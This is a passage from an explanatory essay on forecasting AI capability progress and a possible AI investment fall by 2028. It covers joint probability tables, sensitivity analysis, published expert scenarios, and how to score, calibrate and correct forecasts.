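The capability forecast starts with the trend and its usual error. Over two years, the time horizon has a standard error of a factor of 3.7, or 1.9 doublings, which corresponds to about 9 points on Epoch AI's index. If the errors follow a bell curve, progress has a 54% chance of being on trend, a 23% chance of being slower and a 23% chance of being faster. If there is also a 10% chance that all the leading laboratories double their pace, as METR believes Anthropic has done, the probabilities become roughly 20% slower, 50% on trend and 30% faster. These probabilities apply if investment doesn't fall.

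A fall would shift them towards "slower", though perhaps not by much before the deadline. In the middle case of the earlier table on computing power, progress continues at 36% of its former speed. If progress slowed that much throughout 2028, the index would rise by about 19 points in the two years, and the chance of ending below 21 would be 58%. If it slowed only in the last six months of the year, the index would rise by 23.5 points, and the chance would be 39%. The shorter period is more realistic, because new models appear many months after companies pay for the chips.

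But companies might also cut investment because their latest models had disappointed or because governments had restricted training, and either would slow progress regardless of spending. This justifies putting the probability of slower progress after a fall at the top of the calculated range, at 60%, with 30% for progress on trend and 10% for faster progress. Yoon, in *2026 Predictions*, instead expected a market correction to slow the construction of data centres without stopping frontier research, because he doesn't think data centres are the main limit on it. If he is right and cuts have no common cause with slow progress, the probability of slower progress should be 20% whether or not investment falls.

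With the chosen figures, the overall probability of slower progress is

0.35 × 60% + 0.65 × 20% = 21% + 13% = 34%.

### The joint table

To fill in the table, the forecaster divides the 35% chance of a fall according to where spending ends up. A drop as large as the telecoms one would leave spending roughly level with 2026, so that outcome gets 15 points. Spending lower than in 2026 gets 10, and spending higher than in 2026 despite the fall gets the other 10. Of the 65% without a fall, 5 points go to two years of near stagnation and 60 to growth. For simplicity, the forecaster assumes that the chance of slower progress depends only on whether spending fell, not by how much.

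| Capex in 2028 against 2026 | Slower progress | On trend | Faster progress | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lower | 6% | 3% | 1% | 10% |
| Roughly level | 10% | 7% | 3% | 20% |
| Higher | 18% | 33% | 19% | 70% |
| Total | 34% | 43% | 23% | 100% |

More than half of the probability of slower progress is in the bottom row, where companies spend more than in 2026, so slower progress would be poor evidence of a bust. If it happened, there would be a 62% chance (21/34) that investment had fallen at some point, but only an 18% chance (6/34) that spending was lower than in 2026.

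Each row can also be read as a separate forecast. Progress has a 60% chance of being slower if spending is lower, 50% if it is level and 26% if it is higher. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts of this kind because decision-makers can't tell from a single probability how the outcome would change under different levels of investment. The table shows this only in part, because some of the link between spending and progress comes from common causes. A government that subsidised data centres to keep spending up could not expect to reduce the chance of slower progress from 60% to 26%.

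### What changes the answer most

The table below changes one input at a time. The low reference-class figure, 19%, comes from the earlier illustration that gave software industries half the weight. The high figure, 70%, is the rate for booms whose shares have crashed, which applies directly if the crash in chip shares counts as such a crash.

| Input | Values tried | Investment falls | Slower progress | Both |
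| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Central forecast | | 35% | 34% | 21% |
| Reference class | 19% to 70% | 18–56% | 27–42% | 11–33% |
| Weight on the analogy | 0.5 to 1 | 30–40% | 32–36% | 18–24% |
| Chance of slower progress after a fall | 20% to 80% | 35% | 20–41% | 7–28% |
| Chance of slower progress without a fall | 10% to 30% | 35% | 27.5–40.5% | 21% |

The choice of reference class changes the investment forecast by 38 percentage points, whereas the weight given to the analogy changes it by 10. Much of the 38-point difference depends on whether Nvidia's shareholders count as the equivalent of the railway companies' shareholders, which nobody can settle by collecting more cases.

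The link between money and progress matters most to the capability forecast because its range of defensible values is so wide. For changes of equal size, though, the chance of slower progress without a fall has more effect. Raising it by 10 points adds 6.5 points to the total, compared with 3.5 for the same change in the chance of slower progress after a fall, because the case without a fall is nearly twice as likely. A forecaster who mainly wants to know about capability should therefore spend more time on the trend and its error than on the stock market.

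The weight on the analogy has a surprisingly small effect on the forecast, given how much people argue about it. The estimate is 40% if the analogy holds and 20% if it fails, and these are too close together for the weight to make much difference. It would matter more if the forecaster were confident about what happens when the analogy fails. Changing the reference class and the link together gives a range of 20% to 53% for slower progress.

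### Published probabilities for AI scenarios

Most published forecasts run to 2030 and define slow progress by what AI can do by then, so they are hard to compare with a forecast of how fast AI will improve. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public to divide their probability among three scenarios. The economists gave the slow scenario 39%, the AI experts 38%, the superforecasters 45% and the public 41%, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2026).

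These figures measure something different from the 34% above, although they look close to it. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. METR had measured a 50% time horizon of almost 12 hours by February 2026, as the survey was ending. METR's tasks are tidier than freelance jobs, so AI may not have reached the slow scenario's level in practice. But progress could run well below trend for two years and still exceed that level. The economists gave 47% to the moderate scenario, which has five-day coding tasks and semi-autonomous laboratories, and 14% to the rapid one, in which AI could run a business as well as a competent chief executive (Forecasting Research Institute).

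The institute's regular panel of experts gave different numbers for a similar set of scenarios. *Introducing LEAP* reports that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress. A critic objected that the panel had instead estimated what percentage of its members would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. This matters because someone certain that 28% of the panel will choose "slow" and 49% "moderate" thinks "slow" has no chance of being the most popular answer, yet the summary would record a 28% probability.

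The same panel's forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon are easier to compare because this forecast uses that horizon as its substitute measure. In the spring of 2026, the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and gave a 50% chance of eight hours by 2030. The median superforecaster expected eight hours in 2028. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes 1.2 doublings, and anything under 4.2 doublings across 2027 and 2028 counts as slower progress. So both groups' medians imply that slower progress is more likely than not.

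That is a good reason to ask whether 34% is too low, but these forecasts were out of date almost at once. Before the survey closed, Claude Mythos reached a horizon of 3.1 hours. If the horizon doubled every 131 days from there, it would reach eight hours in about November 2026, four years before the median expert's date. The experts' two answers are also hard to reconcile, since they imply more than one doubling in the last eight months of 2026 and then up to four years for the next 1.2 doublings.

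On investment, the panel forecast data-centre capacity instead of spending. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* puts the median expert's estimate of the capacity of the world's largest data centres at 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024, or growth of 17% a year. Capacity keeps rising as long as companies build more than they retire, so the forecast could hold even if annual spending fell sharply.

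Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four trajectories in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a paper from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. They deliberately give the trajectories no probabilities because they think the evidence can't rule any of them out. But they define each one by how the doubling time of AI's task length changes, so the trajectories can be placed in the columns of the joint table. The calculation below starts from a doubling time of 131 days and runs for two years.

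| OECD trajectory | Rule | Doublings in two years | Column |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Progress stalls | Stops after one more doubling | 1 | Slower |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer | 3.7 | Slower |
| Progress continues | Doubling time unchanged | 5.6 | On trend |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time | 7.8 | Faster |

The central forecast therefore gives 34% to the first two trajectories together, 43% to the third and 23% to the fourth. Hobbs and colleagues used information up to October 2025, when the best 80% horizon they cite was 26 minutes. In their stalled trajectory, the horizon levels off at twice that, or 52 minutes. By May 2026, Claude Mythos had a horizon more than three times as long as that plateau. Progress could still stall, but only at a much higher level than they described.

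The UK Government's *AI Scenarios 2030* also sorts its scenarios by whether progress has slowed, continued or taken off. It describes the slowed group as a world where AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks, which again is a level of capability rather than a rate of progress.

The AI Futures Project's definitions differ most from those used here. Its grading of *AI 2027* put progress at 65–75% of the scenario's pace, but this is not necessarily a forecast of slow progress, because AI can be behind the project's schedule and still ahead of the trend. At 75% of the scenario's pace, its final developments would still arrive in late 2028, and the Capabilities Index would almost certainly be in the "faster" column.

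Some confident forecasts don't require faster progress. In *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, Ren and Khoja (2025) gave a 90% chance that AI would do eight-hour software tasks at 50% success by March 2027, which a model released in February 2026 achieved. They also gave a 65% chance that by the end of 2027, AI could join a company like a remote employee and work alone for weeks. If the 80% horizon keeps doubling every 131 days from 3.1 hours, it will be about 75 hours by then, or two working weeks. Their forecast is therefore close to what the trend implies if scores on METR's tasks carry over to ordinary jobs. The joint table doesn't cover whether they do, so someone could accept every number in it and still reject the 65% forecast.

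## Scoring and correcting the forecasts

No single outcome can prove a 35% forecast right or wrong. The worked forecast gives a 35% chance that the largest AI spenders will cut their investment by the end of 2028, so it is consistent with either outcome. Forecasters can only judge such numbers by scoring many of them together, with a rule that rewards people for saying what they really believe.

### Two scoring rules

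For a single forecast, the Brier score is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The logarithmic score is −ln(q), where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better on both, and forecasters average each score over all their questions.

Suppose two people forecast the same three events, and only A and B happen.

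| Event | Confident forecaster | Brier | Log | Cautious forecaster | Brier | Log |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (happened) | 95% | 0.00 | 0.05 | 70% | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| B (happened) | 90% | 0.01 | 0.11 | 70% | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| C (did not happen) | 95% | 0.90 | 3.00 | 60% | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| Average | | 0.31 | 1.05 | | 0.18 | 0.54 |

The confident forecaster scored better than the cautious one on two of the three events but worse overall. Someone who said 50% every time would also have beaten her, with a Brier score of 0.25 and a log score of 0.69. But if C had happened too, her average Brier score would have been 0.005 and the cautious forecaster's 0.11, so three events are weak evidence of who is better.

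Under both rules, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Someone who believes that an event has a 70% chance expects a Brier score of 0.21 by saying so and 0.30 by claiming certainty. Counting how often a forecaster was on the right side of 50% doesn't reward honesty in this way, because forecasts of 51% and 99% get the same credit.

The Brier and logarithmic rules treat rare events differently. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, Nuño Sempere imagines a world with a 2% chance of a pandemic or other catastrophe each year. Until one happens, people who say 2% have a worse record than people who say almost zero, and there is a two-in-three chance that this lasts at least 20 years. If the catastrophe comes in year 50, a forecaster who said 2% every year has a total Brier score of 0.98, almost the same as the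 1.00 of a rival who always said 0.1%. Their logarithmic totals are further apart, at 4.9 and 7.0. Anyone forecasting an unlikely crash or a sudden jump in capability should therefore report the logarithmic score as well.

### Calibration and discrimination

To measure calibration, forecasters group their predictions by stated probability and compare each group's average probability with how often the events happened. Plotting one against the other gives a reliability diagram, on which a perfectly calibrated forecaster's points lie along the diagonal.

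The choice of groups is arbitrary and can affect how well calibrated the forecasts look. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) found that a plot of rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, changed drastically when they used 9 or 11 groups instead of 10. Their method uses the data to choose the groups, on the condition that the observed frequency never falls as the forecast rises. It also draws a band around the diagonal to show how far a perfectly calibrated forecaster would stray by chance. The band assumes that the cases are independent or at least interchangeable, which is a strong assumption for questions about AI.

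A well-calibrated forecaster may still know almost nothing. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each of them a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. Suppose another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the others. She is miscalibrated, because 20% of her front-runners won rather than 10%, but her forecast is clearly more useful and has a better (lower) Brier score, 0.0085 against 0.0099.

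The Brier score can reward both abilities because it splits into three parts. If wₖ is the share of forecasts in group k, pₖ the stated probability, qₖ the observed frequency and ȳ the overall frequency, then

Brier = Σ wₖ(pₖ − qₖ)² − Σ wₖ(qₖ − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ).

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives this in a few lines. The first sum, called reliability, is the penalty for poor calibration. The second, called resolution, is the credit for telling likely events from unlikely ones. The last term is the score a forecaster would get by always stating the overall frequency.

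*Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (Siegert, 2013) shows how one repeated error can outweigh otherwise accurate forecasts. In its example, events come in six equally common kinds, with true chances of 5%, 15% and so on up to 55%. The forecaster gives the correct chance for the first five kinds but says 100% for the sixth. The penalty for miscalibration is 0.034 and the credit for distinguishing the kinds is 0.029, so the forecaster scores slightly worse than someone who always says 30%, the average chance.

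A score also means little unless we know how often the predicted events happened. Sempere cites a 2023 study in which experts forecasting slow-moving political trends 25 years ahead achieved an apparently excellent Brier score of 0.07. If only 8% of the events happened, someone who always said 8% would have scored about the same.

### Why AI forecasts are hard to score

Few forecasting questions about AI have been resolved yet. Of the 172 questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, 38 had known outcomes three years later.

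Luck can strongly affect a forecaster's record when she has made only a few forecasts. If she gives 70% to each of 20 independent events and is perfectly calibrated, she should expect 14 to happen, with a standard deviation of √(20 × 0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 2. In about 95% of cases, between 10 and 18 will happen, so her record could look as if she should have said 50% or 90%. Narrowing the margin to 10 percentage points either way would take about 80 independent forecasts.

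Outcomes in AI also share causes. One crash could settle questions about Nvidia's revenue, OpenAI's funding, CoreWeave's survival and the number of new data centres in the same month. Twenty forecasts with an average correlation of 0.3 provide only about as much information as three independent ones, by the formula used earlier for historical booms. The number of hits could plausibly range from roughly 4 to all 20.

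Events that share a cause also give gamblers an advantage in contests. Suppose ten events will all happen if AI shares crash and none will if they don't, and that the chance of a crash is 50%. An honest forecaster says 50% for each event and scores 0.25 whatever happens. A gambler who says 90% for each scores 0.01 or 0.81. He averages 0.41, which is much worse, but he beats the honest forecaster half the time, and in a large contest somebody like him will finish first. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who admitted choosing his answers to maximise his chance of winning. They recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, so that no single event decides the ranking.

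The most important questions, such as "Will AI permanently disempower humanity?", resolve too late to show which forecasters to trust. A forecast can also change its own outcome, if a high probability of disaster persuades people to prevent it. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) concludes that forecasting tournaments are badly suited to such risks because feedback is slow and good short-term substitutes are hard to find. Skill at short-range questions may not carry over to long-range ones. Sempere points out that "things will change more slowly than you think" is a good rule for the next year but possibly a bad one for the next twenty.

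### Signposts written down in advance

One remedy is to look for early events that would change the long-range forecast. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and 3 superforecasters about what would change their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their forecasts. On a measure that combines the two estimates, an event that would change the forecast greatly but almost certainly won't happen scores low.

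The new questions that resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting sites. One of the best was whether AI systems would seriously restrict people's rights somewhere by 2030, for example by keeping 5% of a country's adults from voting in a national election. It was 13 times as informative as a well-known bet on the Turing test. These ratios are rough because there were only eight raters. Until the questions resolve, nobody will know whether the raters change their minds as much as they said they would.

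Even good forecasting questions may do little to settle a disagreement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a joint project of people who disagreed about the danger, the median pair differed by 22.7 percentage points. The researchers expected one of the best questions to narrow that gap by about 1.2 points when it resolves in 2030.

Signposts are easier to find for the 2028 forecasts. For example, the forecast chance of an investment fall is 35%. If one of the four companies would announce a lower 2027 budget in 30% of the cases where investment falls and 7% of those where it doesn't, the chance of such an announcement is 0.35 × 30% + 0.65 × 7% = 15%. An announcement would raise the forecast to 10.5/15, or 70%, and no announcement would lower it to 29%. The average of these two forecasts, weighted by the chance of each outcome, must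 equal today's 35%, so a forecaster who expects to raise the forecast in either case should raise it now.

The table gives this signpost and two others, all based on illustrative judgements.

| Signpost | Chance | Forecast affected | If it happens | If it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By the end of February 2027, one of the four companies plans to spend less in 2027 than in 2026 | 15% | Investment fall, 35% | 70% | 29% |
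| By the end of June 2027, OpenAI's run rate passes $75 billion | 43% | Investment fall, 35% | 24% | 43% |
| In 2027, the Capabilities Index gains fewer than 10 points | 28% | Slower progress, 34% | 72% | 19% |

Writing the updates down beforehand stops a forecaster from explaining away bad news. It also exposes signposts that sound important but wouldn't change the forecast.

### Backtests and how hindsight gets in

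In a backtest, a forecaster applies a fixed procedure using only the information available at some earlier date, then scores its predictions against what happened. The steps of the worked forecast could be applied to British railways in 1845, American telecoms in 1999 and cloud computing in 2015, which would give results in a week instead of in 2028.

Hindsight can affect these tests in several ways, one of which is the choice of questions. Paleka and colleagues give the example of asking in 2025, as if it were 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could be resolved by 2025 only if the answer was "no". At least 10% of the questions in one published test set were trivial for similar reasons. Tests built from old news reports also miss companies that closed, because journalists stop writing about them.

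Old data may also contain later information. Enron drastically revised its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and many databases no longer hold the original figures. A search engine restricted to pages from before December 2018 still ranks Wuhan's virology institute prominently, because its algorithm reflects what mattered later. To avoid live search, Ye and colleagues give their AI forecasters a stored archive of 18.8 million news articles, and at each step the tools return only articles dated on or before the forecast date.

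A language model may also have read the answer in training, and even partial recall can greatly reduce its measured error. Suppose that, without any memory of the outcome, the model would have given a 40% chance to an event that happened, for a Brier score of 0.36. If partly remembering a news story moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the score falls by three-quarters, to 0.09.

Researchers usually check for such leaks by comparing a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this can't work, because a model legitimately knows more about the period close to its cutoff. They scored five leading models only on events after their cutoffs, which none of them could have memorised. Four of the five still did better on the older of these events, the pattern that auditors take for leakage.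 Zhang and Stadie suggest looking for a sudden jump in error at the cutoff, or comparing the model with a similar one that can't have seen the answers.

For investment booms, the biggest source of hindsight is the person who designs the procedure, because anybody who picks Bayes factors in 2026 knows that the telecoms companies went bankrupt. A partial remedy is to set the factors using every boom but one, forecast that one, and repeat for each boom in turn. The designer still chose which features to consider after learning what mattered, so a good result deserves less credit than the same result on questions that were unresolved when the forecasts were made.

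### Correcting probabilities and ranges

Suppose events that a forecaster gave a 90% chance happened only 75% of the time. Her forecasts implied odds of 9 to 1, but the actual odds were 3 to 1. Since ln 3 is half of ln 9, she should halve her log-odds. Her next 80% forecast, at odds of 4 to 1, becomes 2 to 1, or 67%.

That correction is too large for a short record, so the n/(n + k) safeguard described earlier applies, with n counting only independent forecasts. If 20 related forecasts carry as much information as three independent ones and k is 10, she applies 3/13 of the correction, which lowers 80% to 77%.

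With hundreds of forecasts, she could estimate the whole correction curve from the data. Dimitriadis and colleagues did this for the European weather centre's rain forecasts for Niamey, and their curve changed every probability from about 40% to 81% into 48%. AI forecasters have far too few cases to do this.

Ranges need a different test. A forecaster's 80% ranges should miss one time in five, so a single miss is no reason to widen them. If only 7 of 10 ranges contain the outcome, that could easily be luck, since a calibrated forecaster would do that badly or worse 32% of the time. A calibrated forecaster would get 5 or fewer only 3% of the time, so that result is a reason to widen the ranges if the questions were independent. On a bell curve, ranges that catch half of all outcomes must be made 1.9 times as wide to catch 80%. For revenue and time horizons, the widening applies to the logarithm,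 as corrections do.

A forecaster whose misses all fall on one side should shift the centre of the range more than widen it. The forecasters who kept underestimating the MATH scores would have gained little by also allowing for worse scores. But a forecaster should widen a range without waiting for misses when the error estimate behind it no longer applies, for instance if METR replaced its tasks with much harder ones.

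### Do the questions inform any decision?

Sempere's more basic complaint is that forecasting questions about AI mostly aren't tied to a decision anyone has to make. His examples from a Metaculus tournament include how many language-processing papers would appear online by 2030 and what share of American GDP software would contribute. Forecasting tournaments began as a way to improve intelligence reports, which officials used. Sempere would rather ask whether a particular line of safety research will succeed, or whether a funder will renew its grants, though he concedes that these may be harder to forecast well. He also thinks forecasting "does OK" compared with the other ways of making sense of AI. His follow-up list, *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023), sorts questions by whether a quick estimate, longer research or a tournament suits them best.

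A former number-one forecaster on the prediction market Manifold renewed the criticism in *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*. He estimates that the effective altruism movement has spent nearly $100 million in charitable money on forecasting, and he sees no decisions that it has demonstrably improved.

Josh Rosenberg, the chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, replied in *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop* that his institute's work has informed AI companies' safety policies and senior American security officials, but that most of the details are confidential. His clearest public example is a grant programme for better AI tests, which a large funder launched partly because the institute's forecasters expected existing tests to become too easy. He admits that the impact has been far from what he hoped. An organiser of the yearly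 AI forecasting surveys gave a different defence in the discussion of the original critique. He wrote that the surveys are meant to establish how fast AI is moving compared with what people expected and to find out who predicts it best, not to guide decisions.

The second defence is stronger because outsiders can check it. Rosenberg may be right about his institute's influence, but confidential successes can't persuade a sceptic, and the institute could have influenced policies without improving them.

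Sempere's complaint also gives forecasters a practical test, which is whether any answer to a question would change a decision. The maker of cooling equipment in the earlier example should pay $6 million to insure against its $20 million loss if the probability of a fall is above 30%. At the current forecast of 35%, it should buy the insurance. If February passes without a lower budget from any of the four companies, the forecast drops to 29% and the company would do better without insurance, so this signpost passes the test. But waiting until February would save only about $200,000 on average, and it would lose money if insurers charged more than about $7.3 million after bad news.
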